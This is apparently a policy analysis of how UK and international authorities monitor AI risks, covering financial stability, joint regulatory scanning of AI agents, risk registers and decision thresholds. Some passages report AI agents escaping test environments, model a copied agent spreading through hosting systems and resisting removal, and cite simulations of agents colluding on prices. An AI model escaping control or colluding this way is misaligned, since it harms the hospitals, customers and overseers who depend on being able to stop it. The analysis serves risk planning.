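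The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing would be circular if, for example, a chipmaker invested £10 billion in an AI developer that spent it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker would report £10 billion in sales, although no outside customer had paid for anything. If the developer then failed, the chipmaker would lose both its investment and a major customer, and lenders to either company might also lose money.

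The Bank of England expected AI-related bonds from the largest technology companies to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Private loans are much harder to trace than bonds, because most bond issuers publish the terms.

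Neither the Bank's 2025 assessment of AI nor the FSB's AI reports listed this financing among their main risks. The authorities noticed it through their routine monitoring of share prices and debt. A team that scans only for what AI systems do would have missed it, so scanning also needs to cover how AI affects investment and borrowing.

### How authorities gather evidence

The FSB's 2024 report on AI named four main vulnerabilities: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyber risk, and weaknesses in models, data and governance. It also warned about fraud, disinformation and AI systems that break rules. For its follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents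 collected data on how widely firms used AI, but only a few collected data on whether AI made markets move together.

Surveys of firms are the most common method. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75 per cent of firms used AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Firms described only 2 per cent of their AI uses as fully autonomous. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, in which 21 per cent of finance and property firms had adopted AI. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, and the Bank counts long-established machine learning as AI. Both figures may therefore be right, and the difference between them does not show that adoption fell.

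Surveys are also infrequent. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series, came two years after the third. At the rate METR most recently estimated, the length of task that AI can complete doubles between six and seven times in two years. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded to the FSB collected data every year, and none collected it more often.

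Supervisors can get more detail by asking individual firms which AI systems they couldn't operate without, though reports on general IT often don't separate out AI. Market intelligence, which mostly means talking to traders and fund managers, is quicker. It is how the Bank of England learned what hedge funds were trying with neural networks, but firms have little reason to reveal a profitable method. The Bank and the FCA also set up a forum with industry, the AI Consortium, in May 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) lists supplier concentration, contagion and AI agents among the subjects of the Consortium's planned report.

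Public data cost less but can mislead. AI's share of patent applications from the largest US banks levelled off in the three years before the FSB's report, while a fortnightly US government survey found that lenders' use of AI rose sharply in 2025. An authority that relied on patents would have thought interest was fading. One explanation for the difference is that banks were buying models instead of inventing them.

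The FSB proposes indicators for each vulnerability but acknowledges that many are only proxies.

| Risk | Proposed indicator | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers | Critical AI services that depend on one supplier or a connected group | How quickly firms could switch |
| Trading alike | Number of firms using each popular model | How the models react to one another |
| Cyberattacks | AI-related attacks on financial firms | AI's role in attacks that firms report as ordinary |
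| Model errors | Supervisors' findings about firms' AI models | Errors that many firms share |
| Fraud | Cases involving deepfakes or invented identities | Cases where the victim never learns that AI was involved |

### Measuring dependence on suppliers

A supplier map records which firms depend on which companies. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If three suppliers provide 50, 30 and 20 per cent of banks' AI services, the index is 50² + 30² + 20², or 3,800. If the first two run their products on the same underlying model, they count as one supplier with 80 per cent of the market when assessing the risk of a fault in that model, which raises the index to 80² + 20², or 6,800.

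Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two units of service, picked at random, depend on the same source. This chance rises from 38 to 68 per cent, although no bank has changed supplier.

Supplier data often don't show which AI model a bank depends on, because a bank's records usually name the company it pays, not that company's own suppliers. The FSB found other reasons. When firms modify an outside model, some record it as a third party's and others as their own. A bank may also download a model without signing a contract. Authorities generally survey financial firms, even though the AI companies are the ones that know which model a service uses. A bank could therefore pay for a backup service without knowing that it uses the same model as the main one.

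The published figures are too coarse to show how concentrated the market is. In the UK survey, the three most common model suppliers made up 44 per cent of those that firms named in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. If these were market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for 2024 could be anywhere from about 650 to 1,940. The 2023 US merger guidelines count a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so this one could be highly concentrated or well below that threshold.

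The index also does not account for what the services do. UK firms rated only about 16 per cent of their third-party AI uses as highly material. A supplier that checks payments and has a tenth of the market could matter more than one that summarises meetings and has half of it.

Authorities could fix much of this by asking which model and which cloud company each critical service runs on, then calculating the index separately for models and for cloud companies. Two services on the same model but different clouds share errors but not necessarily outages, and the reverse is true of two services on the same cloud with different models.

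### The 2026 jump in cyber capability

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the FSB's chair wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He named government bonds, asset prices and private credit as three areas that needed closer monitoring (Mondo Visione (2026)), but did not list cyber risk from AI.

In July, the Bank of England told firms to act on a joint statement on frontier AI that British authorities had issued in May (MLex, *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns*, 2026). The Bank also planned a consultation on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. It warned that firms might have less time to fix software flaws (UK Finance, 2026).

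By the end of August, the FSB (2026) was calling AI's effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" about frontier models. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, asked governments to support the safe release of models. He wanted financial firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that this focus on AI departed from his previous two letters.

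In October the FSB published 12 practices for firms that adopt AI (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). One official said the FSB had drafted them on "an accelerated timeframe" (RegTech Analyst, *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*, 2026).

The earlier reports had identified the risk of AI-enabled attacks. In April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview, the Bank warned that AI could make attacks on the financial system more sophisticated and larger in scale. An industry taskforce was already writing scenarios about it. But neither the Bank nor the FSB had stated a level of AI capability at which firms should act differently. The FSB's main proposed indicator, a count of AI-related attacks, rises only once attackers have the capability. The AI Security Institute's tests, which measure the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, would have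 given earlier warning, and the Bank had said it would work with the institute.

The authorities also lacked some of the means to act. Seers reported for Reuters that, according to Bailey, many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. A financial regulator can't normally stop an AI company from releasing one. The UK has a regime for overseeing suppliers critical to the financial system, with rules dating from November 2024. In 2025, however, the Bank of England described companies that provide data and AI models only as possible future candidates for this oversight.

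### Does AI need its own stress tests?

A stress test checks whether firms' finances or operations could withstand an imagined shock. In 2026 the UK parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, disagreed in a letter that the committee published in April. She wrote that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, which would inform its broader stress tests (PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*). The Bank was also working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading, using tests that focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

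There are good arguments for the Bank's approach. A crash in AI shares would hurt banks in much the same way as any other crash, through bad loans and falling prices, which existing tests cover. Most financial rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and the authorities that the FSB interviewed preferred to keep it that way. One of the main messages of Oezcan (2025), from the FSB's secretariat, is that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities. A test of AI trading would also need data on how models interact, which nobody has.

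The committee has the better case on shared failures. The best-known bank stress tests measure whether a bank has enough capital, but capital can't replace a model that has stopped working. A bank with twice the capital it needs still couldn't make payments if it couldn't check them for fraud. The missing data are also a reason to run a test, because firms would have to find out what they depend on to complete it. In 2025, the Bank itself listed system-wide exercises on AI and operational tests of AI-enabled threats as possible future sources of information.

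An exercise on shared failures can be simple. The Bank could tell every large bank that a popular model will be unavailable for three days, and ask which services would stop and what would replace them. In a second round, it could tell them that the model has been underestimating losses on small business loans for six months. If most banks planned to switch to the same replacement, the Bank would know which supplier to examine next.

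## Scanning jointly across regulators

The Bank of England could run that exercise because it supervises the banks that would take part. No single regulator oversees everything an AI shopping agent does, which includes handling personal data, recommending products, accepting contract terms, making payments and reading websites that may contain scams. In the UK, the ICO covers data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers competition and consumer law, the FCA covers financial services, and Ofcom covers communications and online safety. These four regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

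### What each regulator would miss

Suppose an agent reads a customer's purchase history, chooses a washing machine from a shop that pays the agent's supplier a commission, adds an insurance policy, pays for both and sends the customer's address to a courier, all in 20 seconds. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper, warns about this "bundling" of actions because customers may not experience each step as a separate decision. When something goes wrong, customers may complain to different regulators.

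| Regulator | Its main question | Complaints in a month |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Did the agent need the purchase history, and who else received it? | 60 |
| CMA | Did the agent hide the commission? | 80 |
| FCA | Did the agent need authorisation to arrange the insurance? | 40 |
| Ofcom | Did the agent's search lead customers to scams? | 20 |

Several regulators may receive 200 complaints about an AI agent between them, but if each opens an inquiry only at 100 and none has received that many, none will open one. The same customer may complain to more than one regulator, so they would need to remove duplicates before adding up the complaints. They would also need to record the agent's name and version consistently. They might then find that most of the complaints began in the week of a particular update.

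Regulators can also uncover a different kind of harm by combining their findings. The ICO might accept that an agent needs purchase histories, and the CMA might accept a commission that the supplier discloses. They would have to compare their evidence to discover that the agent uses the histories to find customers who never check prices, then sends them to the shops that pay the highest commission.

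The DRCF's own example is a retailer's assistant that recommends products and arranges refunds. Ofcom's role depends on whether the assistant searches more than one website or database. If it does, it may count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, and its provider would then have to reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content such as fraud. The assistant as first described doesn't compare products across other shops' sites, but the paper later adds this ability to explain Ofcom's interest. A software update could make the same change to a real product, so regulators should recheck who is responsible whenever an agent gains a new ability.

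Some harms appear only when several companies' agents interact. The DRCF cites simulations in which AI agents kept prices above the competitive level, or divided up a market, without being told to cooperate. An investigator who examined only one such agent in real use might find nothing wrong with it. If the same model set prices for both insurance and groceries, the FCA and the CMA might each have only part of the evidence.

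### How the forum scans

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the DRCF in 2020 as a voluntary forum, and the FCA joined a year later. Its horizon scanning team examines technologies that concern several members. To study agentic AI (systems of AI agents that act with little supervision), the team reviewed published research, asked outsiders for their views and held workshops for specialists from all four regulators.

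One workshop used four futures from the ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, which combine low or high capability with low or high adoption. In one, "just good enough to be everywhere", agents are weak but most people use them. The specialists looked for areas where cooperation would save effort or where their rules conflict. A competition specialist might want customers to be able to take years of shopping history to a rival agent, while a data protection specialist would ask whether the rival needs all of it. Such conflicts are easier to settle before companies have built their products.

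Calls for views bring in knowledge that regulators lack, but they also attract respondents with something to gain. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued in its response that regulators should "allow the market to evolve and mature" as far as possible. The DRCF partly corrected for this in its *Call for Input* (2026) by asking which risks consumers would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI.

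### From a call for views to Meta's Muse

AI agents were no longer a weak signal when the DRCF published its *Call for Views* (2025), about two and a half years after Auto-GPT appeared. Their first big consumer test was Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. It had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November 2026, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Meta had launched it in the UK by 24 November.

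| Step | Date | Lead time to 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DRCF asks for views on agentic AI | 10 October 2025 | 13 months |
| CMA issues guidance for businesses that use AI agents | March 2026 | 8 months |
| DRCF publishes its foresight paper | 31 March 2026 | Nearly 8 months |
| The four regulators issue a joint statement on personal agents | 30 October 2026 | 25 days |
| They write to ministers | 16 November 2026 | 8 days |
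| FCA publishes its expectations for AI agents | 24 November 2026 | None |

The regulators had plenty of warning, but most of their advice on personal agents came in the last four weeks. This included the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which explains how existing law applies, and the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The CMA's earlier guidance was for businesses that use agents to serve their customers. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* reports that the CMA told these businesses to fix faulty agents quickly and warned of fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

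The foresight paper had a similar gap. It discussed personal agents in general, but the example it worked through regulator by regulator was an assistant acting for a single shop, whereas Muse acts for the customer. The paper also set no trigger for the regulators to move from research to guidance. A trigger of one million users in another country would have given them more time, though probably only weeks, because Muse spread so fast.

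The regulators still achieved something before or soon after the launch. Meta revised Muse's UK terms in talks with the CMA, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), although the CMA did not disclose which clauses changed. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The FCA warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them from financial rules, according to The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA also wants clear limits on what agents can do.

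Each of these results came from one regulator using its own influence or powers, so it is hard to tell how much the joint scan contributed. The law firm TLT says in *Agentic AI* that the call for views "quickly fed into" the CMA's work on consumer protection. That is plausible, but the CMA had studied algorithms for years and might have written the same guidance anyway.

The letter to ministers is better evidence that joint scanning has a benefit. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes its complaint that companies' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". A regulator that a company had briefed well could have learned this only by talking to the others.

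### Dutch, Australian and medical scanning

Other countries and sectors organise the work differently.

| Body | Main data | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| DRCF | Research, replies to its calls, members' experience | Nobody |
| Dutch data protection authority | Complaints, data breach reports, investigations | Nobody, though MPs can question ministers |
| Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum | Members' research and experience | Nobody |
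| UK medicines regulator (MHRA) | Device registrations, incident reports | Manufacturers |

The Dutch authority coordinates oversight of algorithms across sectors and reports on AI risks about twice a year. The fifth report, in July 2025, focused on emotion recognition, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection authority inquiry into artificial intelligence and algorithms* (2025). The sixth, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), examined recruitment, where both employers and applicants increasingly use AI. It also found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). A scanner who counts declared AI systems will therefore get too low a number.

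The authority publishes urgent findings without waiting for these reports. On 12 February 2026 it warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, which people can run on their own computers. A parliamentary paper, Tweede Kamer (2026), cites the warning and discusses which EU rules might apply. The warning therefore reached the people who could change policy, although this is a weaker result than a rule change.

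The Netherlands has a coordinator, but the Dutch evidence is still not all in one place. In November the country's financial markets authority published its own finding that one in seven consumers had used generative AI assistants for financial questions in the past year (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

Australia's forum, which began in 2022, brings together the regulators for competition, communications, privacy and online safety. It has no financial regulator, so it would have to invite one to cover payments in a scan of shopping agents. The forum published joint papers on language models in 2023 and, in 2024, on models that also handle images and sound. As in Britain, its members act separately. In October 2025, for example, the online safety regulator used its own powers to make four providers of AI companions explain how they protected children.

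The MHRA has firmer data than either forum. Manufacturers must register medical devices before selling them in Great Britain and report serious incidents afterwards, so several reports about one AI tool that reads X-rays can quickly lead to an investigation. Since 2024 the MHRA's AI Airlock programme has worked with manufacturers to test AI devices and find problems that existing rules handle badly. But software generally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people ask about their symptoms may never appear in the MHRA's data.

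### Obstacles to working together

UK law restricts what each of the four DRCF members can pass on about a named company, and an official who breaks the rules may be committing a crime. The laws allow some sharing, mostly for particular purposes. Removing the company's name does little to hide its identity when only a few agents are on the market.

The regulators could avoid much of this problem by producing evidence themselves, since no company would have supplied it in confidence. The CMA has already built AI agents that go through online purchases to detect drip pricing, in which a shop reveals extra charges late in the process. The four regulators could give every popular shopping agent the same 500 tasks each month, and each could check the results for its own concerns. Kathleen McGrath of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership has suggested that the DRCF could lead on experimentation,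 according to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*.

Resources are another difficulty. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA sets its course for 2026-2028 with three strategic priorities* reports that the Dutch authority has a 2026 budget of about €53.5 million, 22 per cent less than the €69 million it says it needs. Members of a forum also differ in what they can observe. The FCA runs programmes in which it observes financial firms testing AI systems, while Ofcom's plans in the foresight paper mostly involve studying how companies adopt them. A joint list of risks could easily give too much weight to finance because the evidence there is better.

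Nobody has to act on the DRCF's findings. The DRCF's paper states that it doesn't indicate any member's policy, and Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, points out that the forum can't break a deadlock between members. By contrast, the EU's scientific panel can send formal alerts about AI models to the European Commission. The DRCF's warnings are also easy to miss, and Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) describes findings about agents fixing prices and stealing credentials as "half-buried" in the paper. The DRCF could improve this modestly by naming one member to lead on each finding and publish a reply by a set date, even if that member plans to do nothing.

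Even this would not help with harms that fall outside the remits of all four regulators. The foresight paper deliberately leaves out wider social and environmental risks. Loosemore argues that nobody senior in the UK government has published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. If an agent claims the wrong benefit, the ICO could examine how it handled personal data, but no DRCF member is responsible for correcting the payment. The DRCF could refer each harm it excludes from the scan to a named government department, so that someone still considers it.

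### Does joint scanning find more?

There is very little evidence on whether regulators find more hazards by scanning jointly. In a blog post on its work with companies, the DRCF says an earlier pilot showed the value of working jointly. But that pilot gave companies joint advice instead of looking for new risks, and the DRCF was judging its own project. *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (MLex, 2026) reports that companies also want regulators to coordinate, but they would benefit from consistent rules whether or not joint scanning finds more hazards.

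Joint scanning could find fewer signals than separate scanning. Suppose four separate teams each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a signal. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94 per cent. A single merged team would need a 94 per cent chance to do as well. Real teams read many of the same sources, which reduces the advantage of keeping them apart. Even so, regulators, like individual scanners, should collect signals separately before they meet.

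The DRCF could test this in its planned scan of consumer robots. Before the first workshop, each regulator would list the hazards it already knew about. Suppose the final list has 20 hazards, of which three were on no regulator's list, 12 were on only one and five were on several. The regulators would have found three new hazards and told each other about 12 more. If nearly all 20 had been on every list, the workshop would have been unnecessary.

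## Moving findings into risk registers and policy

Nobody has to act on a DRCF finding. A national risk register is meant to avoid that problem by assigning each serious risk to a government department, which then has to plan for it. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country.

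### How the UK register works

Officials describe each risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), this is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. Officials then score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

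| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The impact score covers seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and depends mainly on the most severe consequences.

Each risk has a lead department, which assesses it and ensures that response and recovery plans exist, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Expert panels, each with an independent chair, review the assessments. Officials update the classified version on a rolling basis and the public one less often.

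The likelihood covers the next two years for attacks, because malicious threats can change quickly, and the next five for everything else. This split suits AI badly, because an AI agent that damages a hospital's computers by accident would get the five-year period, although AI changes at least as fast as attackers do. The period also affects the score. A hazard with a 2 per cent chance each year has about a 4 per cent chance over two years and 10 per cent over five, so it would score 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident.

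New entries can take a long time to appear. The 2026 register has one called "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The classified version may have changed sooner, but businesses and local planners waited two years for the public entry.

### Where AI appears

The register treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. For example, the UK government says AI can speed up cyberattacks and let less skilled attackers carry them out. Several new entries cover hazards that AI could worsen, including attacks on data infrastructure and water systems, and interference in democracy. A minister told parliament that the spread of AI was one reason for the update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. But AI has no entry of its own in the government's list of the most significant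 risks.

Spreading AI across other register entries can hide its total effect. Suppose AI doubles the likelihood of ten independent risks, from 2 to 4 per cent each. All ten keep a likelihood score of 3, but the chance that at least one of them happens rises from 18 to 34 per cent. Departments already have to show how long-term problems such as AI affect their risks at each update. If they also estimated how much of each likelihood was due to AI, the Cabinet Office could add up the changes.

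AI has its own entry in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which was published in July 2025 and covers 26 problems that cause harm over many years. The entry describes biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and a possible arms race, and maps AI's links to other risks, such as biological weapons. It has no score, responsible department, indicator or trigger. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of this parliament, which could mean 2029. At publication, the AI entry's figure for how fast training compute is growing already came from a 2023 review.

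The government had a good reason to use a different format, because the register is designed for events that start suddenly and need an emergency response. If AI slowly removes entry-level office jobs over ten years, the emergency has no clear start date. Officials could fit this risk into the register only by inventing a sudden crash or by scoring just the small part of the harm that falls within five years. However, in changing the format, the government also dropped the owner and the trigger, which make someone act. A slow risk can still have both, and the trigger could be a set fall in graduate hiring over two consecutive years.

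Loss of control over an AI system fits neither the national risk register nor the *Chronic Risks Analysis* well, because it is very uncertain but could happen suddenly. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include it. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not promise to add them to the national register or say how the department rated them. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* doesn't mention loss of control.

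### From a signal to an agreed response

A department could turn one such hazard into a register entry. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out that AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got out of their testing environments in 2026. The entry below is based on those incidents, but its other details are invented.

| Step | What the department records |
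|---|---|
| Evidence note | Agents from four developers have escaped from tests. High confidence that this happened, low confidence that an agent could survive a determined effort to remove it |
| Outside challenge | A cloud engineer objects that a developer can switch off its own model. An incident responder replies that it can't switch off a copy running on stolen accounts |
| Scenario | A copied agent spreads through a hosting company that serves hospitals and councils, and engineers need five days to remove it |
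| Owner | The science and technology department, with one named official |
| Indicator | The longest time that any agent ran outside a test before its developer noticed, updated every quarter |
| Trigger | Any case longer than 24 hours |
| Agreed response | Spend £5 million on backup systems that let hospitals work without the hosting company |

Without the outside challenge, the department might have planned for an agent that its developer could stop with one command. Naming a single owner matters because the damage would fall on hospitals, so the health and technology departments could each wait for the other to act.

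The indicator is the weakest part of this entry because it relies on developers to report their own failures, and a developer that doesn't look for escaped agents won't find any to report. The department could add the AI Security Institute's tests of whether models can copy themselves, which don't depend on a developer's honesty.

The scenario also leaves out the outcome that many researchers fear most, an agent that nobody can ever remove, because the register's method excludes it as a highly unlikely extreme. That is reasonable for planning hospital backups, but someone should study the extreme case separately so that its exclusion from the register doesn't leave everyone unprepared for it.

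### Working out a decision threshold

Whether the backup systems are worth buying depends on how likely the scenario is. Suppose it would cause £2 billion of losses and the backups would cut them by 20 per cent, or £400 million. If *C* is the cost of a measure, *L* the loss and *r* the share of the loss it prevents, the measure breaks even at a probability of

*p* = *C* / (*rL*).

The break-even probability here is 5/400, or 1.25 per cent, above which the expected saving exceeds the cost. The result depends on the other figures as much as on the likelihood.

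| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| £5 million once, prevents 20% of a £2 billion loss | 1.25% |
| It prevents only 10% | 2.5% |
| The loss is £500 million | 5% |
| The cost is £5 million every year for five years | 6.25% |

The last row is an easy mistake to make. If the probability covers five years, the cost must cover the same five years.

As with the consumer agency's one-hour delay, experts only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. The register's scores are too coarse for this decision, because a likelihood score of 3 covers 1 to 5 per cent. At 1 per cent the backups would lose £1 million on average, while at 5 per cent they would gain £15 million. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government gives an even wider range for the likelihood of a digital outage, from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent.

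The threshold also helps officials choose a trigger. Suppose they think the five-day outage has a 0.5 per cent chance, so they don't buy the backups yet. They also judge that an agent is three times as likely to run unnoticed for a day when such an outage is coming as when it isn't. If an agent does so, their estimate rises to about 1.5 per cent under Bayes' rule, which is enough to justify the purchase. An event that looked alarming in the news would still be a poor trigger if it hardly changed the estimate.

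Officials can also estimate the loss before they know the probability. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. With a loss estimate, a department could calculate the break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth its cost, and then ask whether anyone could confidently say the real probability is lower.

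### When nobody can estimate the probability

Sometimes nobody can tell which side of the threshold a risk falls on. Régis and colleagues present a guide for this situation, which three researchers developed with support from Mila, a Montreal AI institute. The OECD published the article on its AI policy blog on 4 December 2026, but the views are the authors' own. Régis and colleagues argue that past evidence is too limited, and models change too quickly, for policymakers to rely only on forecasts of likelihood and impact. They propose that governments also reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more.

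A hospital could reduce its vulnerability to the escaped agent by fixing known software flaws quickly. It could limit the agent's spread by keeping patient records separate from other systems at the hosting company. The department could stay adaptable by holding some money in reserve and giving each new rule a review date. Most of these steps would also help against criminals and ordinary outages, so they could be worth their cost even if no agent escaped again.

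The UK already plans partly in this way. It prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disrupted services, and keeps stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause. The idea also has political support from the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who wants countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

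But resilience costs money, and officials can justify almost any spending as a way to improve it. A minister with £50 million still has to choose between hospital backups and flood barriers, and that choice involves some judgment about likelihood even if nobody writes it down. Resilience also does little against harm that people can't recover from. The guide's approach is therefore best for choosing among measures against the same hazard, where officials can favour those that work in the most scenarios. Officials choosing between hazards are still better off with a rough threshold than with none.

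### Three international routes

Three international bodies also pass warnings about AI to governments, but only one of them, the EU's scientific panel, can start a legal process.

| Route | What it produces | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | A "qualified alert" about a particular model | The European Commission can investigate, and can restrict the model |
| UN scientific panel | An annual report and shorter briefs | Governments discuss the findings |
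| OECD maturity study | A comparison of four countries' systems | Governments can copy better practice |

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, the panel of independent experts can alert the Commission when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or qualifies for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand information, test the model, tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. However, Article 90 doesn't require the Commission to do any of this, and it sets no deadline. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge the alert system by its results.

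The UN panel has a much weaker link to decisions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It was meant to inform a meeting of governments in Geneva that began five days later, so countries had little time to consult their own experts and prepare positions. The next annual report is due to inform a second meeting in May 2027. The General Assembly also required the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive", so they can't recommend a particular decision to a government. So far the panel has given governments a useful shared starting point for discussion, but it has not clearly changed policy.

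The OECD study rates how advanced Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States are at managing emerging critical risks. But a mature system doesn't always change policy, as Ireland's experience shows. Early editions of its national risk assessment, which began in 2014, warned about both Brexit and a housing shortage. Ireland passed an emergency law for a no-deal Brexit in March 2019, but the housing shortage got worse. Brexit had a deadline and specific laws to fix, whereas the housing shortage built up gradually and had many causes, as many AI risks seem to.

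### Why governments ignore warnings

Political incentives are part of the explanation. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

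Fear of blame can also delay the response to a warning. Early-warning analysts published alerts for 11 months before the 2011 famine in Somalia, but donors sent large sums only after the UN declared it. About 260,000 people died. Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House concluded that donor governments saw more political risk in paying for a crisis that might not happen than in acting late.

Small budget gaps can also delay the work. In July 2004 US officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane flooding New Orleans, 13 months before Katrina flooded the city. They postponed some of the follow-up planning because the emergency agency lacked money for participants' travel. Other urgent work can draw staff away, as when British officials put off some pandemic planning to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. When ministers change, the new team has to learn about warnings its predecessors had already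 heard. By December 2026 Britain had a different prime minister from the one in office when the *Chronic Risks Analysis* came out, and the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* addressed Andy Burnham's new government.

Some warnings don't include a request for a decision. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists examples of measures, but the UK government states that these may not represent current policy. A minister could agree with the whole entry and have nothing to approve or refuse.

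Governments ignore many warnings that come to nothing, but responding to most warnings can still be worthwhile when a response is cheap. If only one warning in 20 came true, a government that spent £5 million on each would pay £100 million to save £400 million. The break-even threshold would be one in 80. Publishing that calculation in advance would also help a minister defend spending on the 19 false alarms.

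### Remedies that governments have tried

The best evidence supports agreeing in advance on both the trigger for action and the money it will release. In July 2020 the UN released about $5 million for Bangladesh when flood forecasts passed levels it had set beforehand, so families received cash before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that didn't get the money. River forecasters can use decades of records to set their triggers. An AI trigger would be much less reliable, so it should first set off a response that is cheap and reversible.

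Another remedy is to require a response to each warning. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary has 90 days by law to accept it or give a signed explanation for refusing. The UK could apply the same rule to each AI warning from the AI Security Institute, a small change that would need no new regulator. The board has an advantage, however, because it usually makes recommendations after a crash, when the harm is beyond dispute.

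The UK has concentrated on outside challenge to its emergency planning. In 2026 the Cabinet Office set up its first team to look for weaknesses in its assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. In December 2025 it also piloted independent panels that will examine plans for the worst crises. Both are sensible, but they test how well the country would respond to scenarios already on the risk register and would not add a new AI hazard to it.

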